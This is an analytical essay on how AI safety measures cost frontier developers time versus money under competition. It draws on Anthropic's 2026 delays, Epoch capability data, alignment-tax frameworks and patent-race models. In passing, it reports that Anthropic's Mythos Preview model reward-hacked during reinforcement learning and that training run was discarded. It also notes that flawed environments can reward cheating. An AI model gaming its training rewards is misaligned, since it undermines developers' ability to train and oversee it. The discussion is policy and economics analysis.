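# Delay costs and fixed costs of AI safety measures under competition

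## The race between AI developers and the price of safety

A handful of companies train frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The main ones in the United States are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are among the strongest in China. Each tries to reach the next level of capability before its rivals. Each also does some work to make its models safe. Staff test the models for dangerous abilities, train them to behave as intended (the alignment problem), and protect their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. This work takes money and time, and a company in a race may weigh the two differently. If it minds delay much more than expense, it may adopt expensive safeguards voluntarily but refuse slow ones unless its rivals have to accept them too.

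A developer that skips safety work can overtake one that does it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and make the risks of AI more acute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he claimed that competition can also encourage safety. He writes that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, the company asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral source, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means that safety work can recover some of its cost.

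### The alignment tax

Researchers call the extra cost of a safe AI system, compared with an equally capable unsafe one, the alignment tax or safety tax. The idea owes much to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and the EA Forum's entry on the term cites his 2020 talk *Current work in AI alignment* as its source. *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum for AI safety research, explains that the tax can be extra developer time, extra compute (the processing power used to train and run a model) or lower performance, not just money.

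The tax is the difference between a safe model and an equally capable unsafe one. Suppose a company could finish an unsafe model in twelve months for $2 billion, and a safe model of the same ability in thirteen months for $2.3 billion. The tax is then one month plus $300 million. If the company instead keeps to the original date and budget and ends up with a safe but weaker model, the tax is the lost capability.

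If there is no alignment tax, a developer gives up nothing by aligning its system and has no reason to deploy an unaligned version. LessWrong describes the maximum tax as the case where alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so the developer either deploys something unaligned or gets no benefit from AI. The actual tax presumably lies between these extremes, and Christiano distinguishes two approaches to it. One is to get companies and governments to pay the tax, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align.

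Both approaches treat the tax as a single quantity, which is convenient but obscures how much of it is money and how much is delay. Two measures that cost the same in dollars can differ a good deal in how many weeks they take, so a company might accept one and refuse the other.

### Where a model can be held up

A frontier model goes through roughly six stages: research, pre-training, reinforcement learning, testing, internal use and release. Safety work can delay it at any of them. Most of the examples below come from Anthropic's conduct in 2026, largely because the company has described it publicly.

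In the research stage, staff try out new algorithms and data on a small scale. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic now assesses significant algorithmic advances for safety and monitorability (how easily people can oversee the resulting model) before using them in training. The next stage is pre-training, in which the model acquires its general abilities from a very large body of data. Anthropic postponed this stage for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Developers build these tasks, called environments, and a poorly designed one can reward cheating. Mathur reports that Anthropic is strengthening its environments to improve alignment.

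Pre-training is the first stage of training a model and was for years the largest, but it no longer uses the most compute. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, cites SemiAnalysis estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Between early 2024 and late 2026, pre-training's share of their compute is projected to fall from 67% to 7%, while the share of post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, is projected to rise from about 5% to 55%. A developer that stops pre-training can therefore still use most of its machines for other work, although every later stage of that model has to wait.

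Once training ends, the developer and sometimes outside evaluators test the model. At present the developer mostly decides how long testing takes. Amodei has proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties. Under his proposal, regulators could block a model's release, or even its internal use, if they found the risk unacceptable.

Internal use means use by the company's own staff, and one of its main purposes is to help build the next model. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model internally. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, describes this rule as an embargo that nobody outside can watch. Release to customers comes last. The largest recent delay at this stage was for Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company held back from February to June 2026.

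How much a delay sets a company back depends on the stage at which it occurs. A hold before pre-training postpones every later stage, while a hold at release postpones revenue but the company's researchers can use the model in the meantime.

### Leads in released models and in internal ones

A lead is the time by which one developer is ahead of another in capability. If one firm reaches a given level in March and another reaches it in June, the lead is three months. Measuring the lead in time rather than in test scores makes it directly comparable to the length of a delay. A race is close when the lead is small compared with the delays at issue and with the uncertainty about who will finish first.

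Outsiders can usually date a model only by its release, and release dates may understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, whereas there is evidence that Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The article adds two months to the lead to correct for this, a figure that is its author's personal estimate.

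The Mythos case shows how the two kinds of lead can diverge. In October 2026 Amodei wrote on X that by holding the model back Anthropic had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches). Holding a model back reduces the lead in released models, on which sales depend, but it need not reduce the lead in internal models, on which progress towards the next model depends. Unfortunately, outsiders cannot check the internal lead. Tech Trenches complains of the pre-training delay that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company's own documents are the only source for both the plan and the change to it.

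### How close the race was in late 2026

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei made the remark to show that a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, so a close race suited his argument, but independent measurements match his estimates fairly well.

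The most useful of them come from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines the results of many benchmarks (standardised tests of AI systems) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found in a later analysis that the best score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, or a little over one point a month. The table applies that rate to four models from Epoch's data for the end of 2025. Epoch does not publish the conversion to months, which is simple arithmetic.

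| Model | Developer | Release | Index score | Confidence interval | Months behind the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–159.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 152.0 | 148.8–157.2 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 149.9 | 146.7–152.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 145.3 | 139.8–153.2 | 7.5 |

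The three American flagship models were within about three and a half months of one another. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the data cannot establish with any certainty which firm was ahead.

Epoch calculates the gap between the two countries differently. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese score and measures how long ago the leading American model was last at or below that level, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag averages seven months and ranges from four to 14. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was by then eight months old. The gap does not seem to have closed since. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.7 in Epoch's data, roughly the level OpenAI had reached with GPT-5 eight and a half months earlier. In December 2026,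 ChinaTalk still put China about six to seven months behind.

Another way to judge how close the race is is to count how often the leader changes. GPT-4 held first place on Epoch's index for about a year. The second-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus took it in February 2024, and the median stay was about seven weeks. These figures count models, and a company sometimes displaces its own. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, for example, both appear in Epoch's list of record-setters. The typical company therefore stays in front somewhat longer than the typical model.

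User preferences also suggest that the leading models are close. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic stood at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494, OpenAI at 1,481, Alibaba at 1,449 and DeepSeek at 1,424. The ratings work like those in chess, and under the standard chess formula Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters would prefer its model about 53% of the time. Against DeepSeek the figure would still be only about 61%, so a casual user might well not notice the difference.

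### What the measurements miss

None of these measures covers models that a company has not released, and this is probably their largest gap. They have other weaknesses too.

Epoch fits its index to all the data at once, so a model's score can change when Epoch adds results for other models. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 in one Epoch dataset and 159.4 in another. That difference of about two points equals nearly two months of frontier progress, about the same as the gap between Google and OpenAI in the table above, so the index is too coarse to measure leads of a few weeks.

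Developers can also tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the index overestimates such models. The effect may be large for open models, whose weights anyone can download. *How far behind are open models* found that they trail the best closed models by roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open, so a lag that Epoch measures at seven months may be longer in practice.

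How much progress a lead of a given number of months represents also depends on how fast capabilities are improving. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that the nonprofit METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a three-month lead represents about as much progress as a six-month lead did the year before.

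Finally, there is no agreed view of how large a lead is enough to allow slowing down. In his September essay, Amodei argued that US companies' lead over Chinese ones limits how far democracies can slow down. Qian spoke to people in Washington who wanted the US to get further ahead before it slowed. She asked them how large the lead should be, and none had a clear answer. She suspects that perceptions of China matter more here than benchmarks do. If so, a developer may act as though the race were closer than the data indicate.

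### A billion dollars or six weeks

A hypothetical US developer with a three-month lead is about to train a new model. It can make the model acceptably safe either by spending a billion dollars on safeguards and keeping to its schedule, or by spending nothing and waiting six weeks. WPXI reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, and the safeguards would cost a little over 1% of that. Six weeks is almost half of the developer's lead, and nearly as long as the median model has lasted at the top of Epoch's index, so the developer may resist the delay more than the spending.

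## Four ways a safety measure can cost a developer

Most safety measures cost a developer several things at once, so few real choices are as simple as one between a billion dollars and six weeks. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up "revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. These losses differ because a company can raise money to replace lost revenue but may have no way to make up lost time.

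### Weeks, dollars and lost capability

A delay cost is the time a safety measure adds before a developer reaches a capability or releases a model. A fixed cost is a one-off outlay of money, compute or engineering that does not itself cause delay, such as the price of a more secure data centre. A running cost, such as the compute for monitoring a model's outputs, recurs for as long as people use the model. A performance cost is a loss of capability or usefulness, as when a model refuses harmless requests.

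Four numbers describe the burden any safety measure puts on a developer: weeks of delay, dollars spent once, dollars per unit of use, and capability lost. Suppose a monitoring system costs $20 million to build, adds 50 cents to the cost of every thousand queries, wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand, and leaves the release date unchanged. The developer spends F + rN in total, where F is the fixed cost ($20 million here), r is the running cost per query ($0.0005), and N is the number of queries. This total doesn't include delay or lost capability.

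Each number is the difference between a developer with the measure and the same developer without it, so work the developer would have done anyway does not count. PM&C's *Regulatory Burden Measurement Framework* (2026), a guide to costing regulation from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, uses the same rule. If a new law requires airports to have a perimeter fence, and airports normally build fences, the law may add no burden. A developer that would spend a fortnight looking for ordinary bugs cannot attribute that fortnight to safety, even if the search also turns up dangerous behaviour.

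An estimate of delay also has to specify which date is delayed, because delaying a release need not slow the developer's own progress. It needs a unit as well. PM&C measures delay in money, as the expenses and lost income of a business waiting for approval. This works tolerably well in a settled market. In a race, weeks are probably the better unit, because the monetary value of a week depends on how close the rivals are, which the developer knows only roughly.

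### Kokotajlo's three kinds of competitiveness

In *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo drew a similar distinction between three properties of whole AI systems, each a matter of degree. A system is date-competitive if its developer can create it sooner than competing systems, or not much later. It is cost-competitive if it costs less to build or operate than competing systems, and performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks as well as they do.

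Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, later made nearly the same division independently. His *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) splits the alignment tax into performance taxes, development taxes (researchers' effort, compute and payments for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes. The table matches both schemes to the four kinds of cost.

| Kind of cost | Unit | Kokotajlo's term for what it reduces | Leike's term |
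|---|---|---|---|
| Delay cost | Weeks | Date-competitiveness | Time-to-deployment tax |
| Fixed cost | Dollars, once | Cost-competitiveness | Development tax |
| Running cost | Dollars per unit of use | Cost-competitiveness | Part of the performance tax |
| Performance cost | Capability lost | Performance-competitiveness | Performance tax |

The categories do not match exactly. Leike measures the time to deployment from when a pre-trained model exists, so Anthropic's postponement of pre-training would not count as a time-to-deployment tax. Kokotajlo combines the costs of building and operating a system, although only operating costs grow with use.

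The cost of a safety measure is how much worse off it leaves the developer, but whether the developer stays competitive also depends on its rivals. A developer with a three-month lead can accept a six-week delay and still finish about seven weeks ahead, so its system remains date-competitive. The same delay would put a developer with a one-week lead five weeks behind.

A system can be strong in two of Kokotajlo's three respects and still lose because of the third. In one of his scenarios, an AI system that reaches a certain level improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage. A rival project whose system is twice as capable and half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, loses. In another scenario, AI agents gradually come to dominate the world economy over several decades. A 100-day delay hardly matters there, and the slower project would presumably win because its system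 is better and cheaper.

Kokotajlo applied the same test to proposals for making AI safe. He thought value learning, which trains state-of-the-art systems to have human values, would do very well on performance and fairly well on cost but poorly on date, because it is hard to get right. Iterated distillation and amplification trains AI systems to imitate humans and then scales them up. He judged it decent on date but weaker on cost and performance. He called these judgements "mere hot takes". A commenter replied that iterated distillation and amplification is meant to keep its overhead in cost and performance to about 10%.

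In the comments on *Three kinds of competitiveness*, one reader suggested merging cost and performance, since a developer can usually trade one for the other. Kokotajlo answered that the rate of exchange depends on the kind of competition. Doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter in a gradual economic contest, but to a hundredth in a political conflict decided by strategy. Another reader merged cost and date into a single measure of how hard a system is to train. Kokotajlo replied that the two vary independently and may even move in opposite directions. A well-specified safety scheme might need vast amounts of compute, while a vaguer one might need little compute but a lot of adjustment and cautious testing. He offered no data for this, but if he is right, a single measure combining time and money would hide the difference between the two schemes.

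Kokotajlo defined date-competitiveness by when a developer can build a system, but he also wondered whether to use the date on which it actually does so. The actual date is the right one for voluntary pauses. If a developer could finish a model in June but chooses to wait until September, the earliest possible date is still June, so a measure based on that date leaves out the three-month delay.

### A three-week test during a four-week launch preparation

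Suppose a developer needs four weeks to prepare a finished model for launch by writing documentation, setting up servers and briefing customers. A separate team starts a three-week safety test when the preparation begins. The test finishes first, so it doesn't delay the launch, but the developer still pays for the testers and the compute. A six-week test would delay the launch by two weeks. When both start on the same day, the delay is the length of the test minus the length of the preparation, or zero if the test is shorter.

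PM&C makes the same calculation for a business whose product takes six months to approve. If the business could have started trading on the day it applied, it loses six months of sales. If it needs four months to get ready anyway, it loses only two.

A three-week safety test that runs alongside four weeks of launch preparation causes no delay, but that can easily change. If the test reveals a fault that takes two weeks to repair, the launch slips by a week. If a rival's release prompts the company to cut its preparation to two weeks, the same test also delays the launch by a week. How long a test delays a launch therefore depends on the rest of the schedule as well as on the test's own length.

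### Discarded training and idle machines

A single decision can add both a fixed cost and a delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model in February 2026, after the model showed signs of reward hacking (earning rewards in training without doing the assigned task). The compute for those three days was a fixed cost. Repeating the work at the same speed would take another three days, and repairing the training environments may have taken longer. If the schedule had slack, the release may have slipped by less.

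Equipment raises a similar problem. In PM&C's example, a business buys a machine to comply with a policy, and a delayed application leaves it idle for two months. The purchase is a compliance cost and the idleness is a delay cost. An AI developer could face the same situation with a highly restricted computing cluster, like those Mathur reports Anthropic has set up for its most sensitive models. The price of the cluster is a fixed cost. If it sat unused for two months while staff finished a security review, and the next model had to wait for it, the developer should add two months of delay. Adding the lost revenue as a dollar cost too would count the same two months twice.

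The length of a delay is sometimes unclear from the available facts. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for roughly a month while staff rebuilt the underlying software and repaired faulty environments. The company does not say how much later any model arrived because of the freeze, so the delay could be anywhere from nothing to a month or more.

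### A filter on the model's outputs

An output filter is a second, usually smaller model that checks what the main model produces and blocks anything dangerous. Anthropic runs such classifiers on both the inputs and the outputs of its released models to stop prohibited cyber activity, such as developing malware. Engineers have to build the filter and connect it to the model, which is a fixed cost. The filter then uses some compute on every query, which is a running cost. It will also make mistakes. It may block a security specialist who is analysing malware to defend a network, which is a performance cost. If the engineers finish before the model is ready for release, the filter causes no delay.

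The developer can trade some of these costs for others. A stricter filter catches more misuse but blocks more harmless requests. A larger filter may make fewer mistakes but needs more compute for each query. The cost of an output filter therefore depends on the particular filter and its setting.

To convert the performance cost into money as well, Leike suggests measuring how much extra compute the safer model needs to match the original. If the developer always has to generate two answers and pick the better one, the tax is 100%. Leike puts the tax at 40% if the model needs four attempts on a tenth of all tasks. But if only extra attempts count, as in the first example, the figure should be 30%, because the developer would have paid for one of the four attempts anyway.

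This conversion works for a loss of accuracy but generally not for refusals. If a filter blocks a harmless question, asking four times will usually produce four refusals. Lost capability therefore needs its own unit. For a filter, a reasonable choice is the share of harmless requests it blocks.

The performance cost can also be negative, meaning that a safety measure makes the product more useful. Leike gives the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose alignment training taught it to follow instructions. On average, human evaluators preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Leike cautions that this comparison does not account for content restrictions, which might have made InstructGPT less useful for some customers.

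### Moving engineers from capability work to safety work

When a company moves an engineer from one team to another, the salary stays the same, so an accountant would record no new expense. The cost is the work the engineer would otherwise have done, and it can take several forms.

In spring 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers also left pre-training and reinforcement learning for a time to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Moving the product engineers probably meant that customers got some features later, but it need not have slowed the next model. Moving the researchers is more likely to have slowed it, depending on what was holding the model up. A researcher can work on security for a month without delaying a training run that is waiting for chips, but a run that is waiting for that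 researcher's code may start a month late. The model may also arrive on time but be weaker because nobody had time to improve its algorithms, in which case the move has a performance cost instead of a delay cost.

If the company could find suitable people quickly enough, it could hire replacements, losing less time but spending more money.

Anthropic made similar moves later in the year, when it also postponed pre-training by six weeks. Mathur reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects, mostly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (the running of finished models), and was moving more than 100 others. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post objected that moving so many researchers was a cost on top of the delay. The objection is reasonable, but the two costs may overlap. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’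 on AI improving itself, CEO says*, the postponement helped the company move people into security and monitoring. If moving them would have delayed pre-training by six weeks anyway, the postponement already includes that delay. The moves add further delay only if they slow the company after January or slow another project.

### The same measure at different companies

Experience can greatly shorten the delay. Leike writes that OpenAI's alignment training of GPT-3 took about nine months, but that by the time of writing the company could produce a fairly good model in three because it could reuse much of its code and data. A newcomer that had to build everything itself might have needed closer to nine months. Leike also warns that this advantage might not last, since more capable models will eventually need new alignment methods.

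How a developer distributes its models also affects how long a safety measure delays it and how much the measure costs to run. A developer that sells access through its own servers may need weeks to prepare a launch, and a three-week test can fit into that time. One that publishes its weights may be ready in days, so the same test could delay it by most of three weeks. An output filter costs a developer that publishes its weights almost nothing to run, because other people operate the model. But those people can also remove the filter, so it offers much less protection.

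The effect of a safety measure also depends on the developer's size. PM&C advises officials to consider small, medium and large businesses separately where a policy affects them very differently. A large AI company can pay for a $50 million security upgrade out of cash, but a start-up may have to raise the money first, which adds a delay of however many weeks the fundraising takes.

### Fixed costs are not necessarily small

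A fixed cost does not grow with time or use, but it can be large or small. Leike's rough guess is that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that expense did not depend on the model's size, so it would have been much larger relative to the cost of developing a model a tenth of the size.

A large fixed cost can also be cheaper in the long run than a running cost that looks trivial. Suppose one safeguard costs $200 million to build and nothing to run, while another costs nothing to build and $2 per thousand queries to run. At a billion queries a day, the second costs $2 million a day, so it matches the first after 100 days and reaches $730 million after a year. For this reason, one commenter on *Three Kinds of Competitiveness* argued that a developer can sustain a large disadvantage in building costs more easily than one in running costs. Kokotajlo, in the same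 discussion, expected running costs to matter much less than the costs of creating a system. The two claims are compatible because Kokotajlo was thinking about who would control the future, and the first powerful system might settle that before its running costs had time to add up.

A fixed cost is also less of a burden the longer the developer can use the safeguard. PM&C spreads start-up costs over ten years by default, which would turn $200 million into $20 million a year. Ten years would be far too long for a safeguard that works with only one model, since a rival may overtake that model within months, but it would be more reasonable for a secure data centre that can house several generations of models.

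Some alignment work falls between these cases because the company pays for it once per model, however many people use that model, but has to repeat it for every new one. Leike considers a company that uses AI systems to do this work. If the compute for it would normally cost 1% of a new model's development budget, and safer AI systems need eleven times as much compute to do the same job, the cost rises to 11% of the budget.

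## Why lost time can cost more than money in a close race

The case for preferring a billion-dollar bill to a six-week delay in a close race has four premises:

1. Arriving first at some level of capability is worth much more than arriving second.
2. Leads are short compared with the delays that safety measures cause.
3. A developer cannot readily buy back the time it loses.
4. A developer can pay a fixed cost without slowing down.

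If all four premises hold, a delay puts the whole prize at risk, while a fixed cost only reduces it by a known amount. But each premise holds only to some degree, and a small model shows how much this comparison depends on that degree.

### The price of six weeks

Suppose two developers race for a single prize and the loser gets nothing. Let V be the value of the prize and L the lead, in months, that one of them expects to have at the finish. (L is negative if that developer expects to finish behind.) Research is unpredictable, so the actual gap will differ from L. Assume that it follows a bell curve around L with a standard deviation of σ months. A safety measure that makes the developer finish d months later shifts the whole curve by d, and the developer's chance of winning becomes

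Φ((L − d)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(−1) is about 16%. The cost of the delay is the prize multiplied by the fall in the chance of winning:

V × [Φ(L/σ) − Φ((L − d)/σ)]

The part in brackets is the probability that the developer would have won by less than d months without the delay. A six-week delay changes the result only if the developer would otherwise have won by less than six weeks. It makes no difference to a developer that would have lost anyway or would have won by a year.

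The table takes a prize of $100 billion and a delay of 1.5 months. These are illustrative assumptions, not estimates of any real race.

| Expected position | σ | Chance of winning without the delay | Chance with the delay | Cost of the delay | Cost of a $1 billion safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 3 months | 50% | 31% | $19 billion | $1 billion |
| 3 months ahead | 3 months | 84% | 69% | $15 billion | $1 billion |
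| 9 months ahead | 3 months | 99.9% | 99.4% | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| 9 months behind | 3 months | 0.13% | 0.02% | $0.1 billion | $1 billion |
| Level | 12 months | 50% | 45% | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| 9 months ahead | 12 months | 77% | 73% | $4 billion | $1 billion |

In a level race with σ at three months, the delay costs 19 times as much as the safeguard. For a developer nine months ahead, it costs half as much as the safeguard, and for one nine months behind, about a tenth as much. The delay costs more than the safeguard for any developer between roughly six and a half months behind and eight months ahead. The comparison also depends on the safeguard's price, which is $1 billion in every row. At $25 billion, the safeguard would cost more than the delay in every row.

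Greater uncertainty makes the delay cheaper in a level race, because six weeks is then small compared with the random variation in finishing dates. Raising σ from three to 12 months cuts the cost from about $19 billion to about $5 billion. For a developer with a long lead, greater uncertainty makes the delay more expensive, because a nine-month lead is then less secure. The claim that lost time costs far more than money therefore applies to close races, and it is strongest when the developers are nearly level and can predict their finishing dates fairly well.

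Economists have found a similar pattern in patent races, in which firms compete to be first with an invention. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, describes races in which firms compete hard while they are nearly even and the others drop out once one firm gets far enough ahead. However, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert's 2006 survey of research on competition and innovation, reports that in simulations by Doraszelski (2003) firms do not always compete hardest when they are level.

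### How much more first place is worth

In the model, the winner gets everything, roughly as a patent holder does if nobody can invent around the patent. AI developers have no such protection. Gilbert explains that without an exclusive right, anyone can independently discover the technology and use it, so the first inventor benefits more than the others only if secrecy gives it a head start or it already dominates the industry. The top position on Epoch's index changes hands quickly, which does not suggest that the winner keeps the prize.

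Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) model of two AI firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has no winner. A firm's profit at any moment is exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α and β are positive constants. Profit rises smoothly with A and falls smoothly with B. If a delay lowers a firm's capability by a given amount, its profit falls by the same percentage whether the firm is level with its rival, far ahead or far behind. Delay still reduces profit in this model, but a close race does not make the percentage loss larger.

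If second place is also worth something, V is the difference in value between first and second place. If the winner gets $100 billion and the runner-up $60 billion, V is $40 billion, and a six-week delay in a level race costs about $7.7 billion. The delay costs more than the $1 billion safeguard unless V is about $5 billion or less.

In a close race, losing time can hurt a developer more than losing money only if there is a jump in value between second place and first. The size of that jump probably depends on what the developers are racing towards. For an ordinary product release it may be small, because customers can switch when a better model appears a few weeks later. For a system that speeds up AI research itself, a small lead might grow into a large one, as in Kokotajlo's scenario of a decisive advantage. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the second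 kind of race and finds that competition for a commercial prize supplies most of the pressure to go fast. But Gan assumes how fast the labs race and then sets the strength of the competition to match, so this is not independent evidence that the prize is large.

### Delays shorter than the lead

Many of the delays developers have accepted are shorter than their leads. Anthropic's 14-day wait before internal use is a small part of a three-month lead, and even its six-week postponement of pre-training is short compared with the roughly six months between the leading American and Chinese models.

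Even a delay shorter than the lead makes winning less likely. In the table, a six-week delay uses up only half the lead of a developer three months ahead, but it cuts the developer's chance of winning from 84% to 69%, a loss worth $15 billion. A half-month delay costs a developer that is tied about $6.6 billion. Judging whether a race is close therefore requires comparing the lead with the delay and the uncertainty together. By that measure, the leading American companies do seem close to one another.

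Short delays can also add up. A developer with a three-month lead would lose it by postponing two successive models by six weeks each, if each postponement also delayed everything that followed.

The objection is stronger when rivals are far behind. With a lead of seven months and σ at three months, the six-week delay costs about $2.4 billion, an eighth of its cost in a level race. On these assumptions, an American company that cites Chinese competition to justify refusing a short delay therefore has a weaker case than one that cites an American competitor a few weeks behind it. The company could answer that it doesn't know how advanced its rivals' unreleased models are. That amounts to claiming a larger σ, which does make delay more expensive in the table for a developer with a long lead.

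### Buying back lost time

In one of Fudenberg and colleagues' models, a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment depends on its experience, meaning the total time it has spent on research. Both firms gain experience at the same rate, so the one that starts later can never catch up. Because research would be profitable for one firm alone but not for two that both continue until the discovery, the late starter drops out immediately, however small the other's head start.

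If both firms continued, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to expect a profit even with a competitor. From then on it would certainly stay in the race, and the follower, still expecting a loss, would have to leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to begin.

The result depends on the assumption that a follower cannot get ahead in experience. The same paper shows that a follower can get ahead if research has two stages, because a firm that is behind in the first stage may still complete it first by luck. Gilbert reports that in Doraszelski's simulations, a firm with less accumulated research may also outspend the leader, because the leader can cut back and rely on the knowledge it already has.

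Growth in compute can also recover some of the lost time. Gan models the period between an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that devotes half of its compute to capability research takes 18 months, while one that devotes a quarter takes 22.1 months rather than 36. Gan assumes diminishing returns to compute, so halving it slows research by only about 30%, which alone would give about 25.5 months. The lab's total compute also doubles every six months, so a slower lab does its later research with more compute, which saves about three more months.

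These figures weaken the premise but do not refute it, because a loss of about four months still exceeds a three-month lead. The rival's compute is also growing, so growth alone will not restore the slower lab's lead.

A developer might be able to make up for a delay by spending more on research. If a six-week delay would otherwise cost it $19 billion, but it could recover the time by spending $3 billion on extra compute and staff, the delay would cost it only $3 billion, because the cost of a delay can never exceed the price of making up for it. But a developer in a level race has strong reason to speed up its research even if it adopts no safety measures. If it could gain six weeks worth $19 billion by spending $3 billion, it should have done so already. After a delay, the only ways left to speed up are those it had thought too expensive or failed to notice. Recovering the time is therefore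 likely to be costly in the races where it matters most, unless the developer can learn cheaply from those ahead of it.

### Money that does not slow the work

A lab can pay out a billion dollars from its bank account without delaying its research, but diverting chips can slow that research down. In Gan's model, serving customers, improving capabilities and doing safety research all compete for the same compute. If the lab in that model moves five percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety, Gan's formula implies that it finishes in 18.6 months instead of 18. At the prices in the table, this delay of about two and a half weeks would cost a level developer nearly $8 billion.

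The developer can avoid the delay by diverting compute from its customers, at the cost of revenue. It can also rent more chips, if any are available. So the premise is most likely to hold for safeguards that the developer can buy from outside, such as building work or an external audit, and less likely to hold for those that need its own chips and researchers. Even then, the developer can often choose whether to lose revenue or time.

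### More rivals and each firm's effort

The timing of a firm's research costs can affect whether it tries harder when a race becomes more competitive. Two early papers on patent races reached opposite conclusions because they treated these costs differently.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, considers a number of identical firms. Each spends an amount x on research at the start, and this gives it a success rate h, its chance per unit of time of making the discovery. Spending more raises h, though with diminishing returns beyond some point. The first to succeed wins the prize. If a is the combined success rate of a firm's rivals, r is the discount rate and V is the value of the prize when the firm wins it, the firm's expected profit is

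V × h/(a + h + r) − x

The firm pays x whether it wins or loses and however long the race lasts. When more rivals enter, an extra dollar of research is less likely to decide the outcome but still costs a full dollar, so each firm spends less. Even so, the first discovery comes sooner because more firms are trying.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, change the way firms pay. Each firm pays a fixed cost F to enter and then spends x per year until somebody wins. Expected profit becomes

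(V × h − x)/(a + h + r) − F

More rivals still reduce a firm's chance of winning, but they also end the race sooner, so the firm expects to pay x for a shorter time. This lowers the expected cost of spending an extra dollar a year by enough to outweigh the lower chance of winning, so each firm now spends at a higher rate when it has more rivals.

To illustrate the reversal, suppose the prize is $100 billion, firms do not discount the future, and spending $10 billion gives a success rate of 0.3 a year, or an average wait of 40 months for a firm working alone. Quadrupling the spending doubles the rate. The two models then give these results.

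| | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| Loury: each firm's outlay at the start | $12.5 billion | $8 billion |
| Loury: average time to the first success | 18 months | 9 months |
| Lee and Wilde: each firm's spending per year | $10 billion | $17.8 billion |
| Lee and Wilde: average time to the first success | 20 months | 6 months |
| Lee and Wilde: each firm's average total spending | $16.7 billion | $8.9 billion |

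With five firms instead of two, each of Loury's firms cuts its outlay by about a third. Each of Lee and Wilde's firms works faster and spends nearly 80% more per year, but the race is so much shorter that its total spending falls by about half.

In *R&D Investment in Strategic Settings*, a survey of patent races, Castañeda Sabido (1994) associates the lump-sum model with technologies whose development costs are mainly fixed. AI development has both fixed and ongoing costs. A company that builds a data centre pays much of the price before it knows who will win, but it can stop paying for rented compute and salaries if the race ends. So neither model alone can settle whether another competitor would make the existing AI developers try harder.

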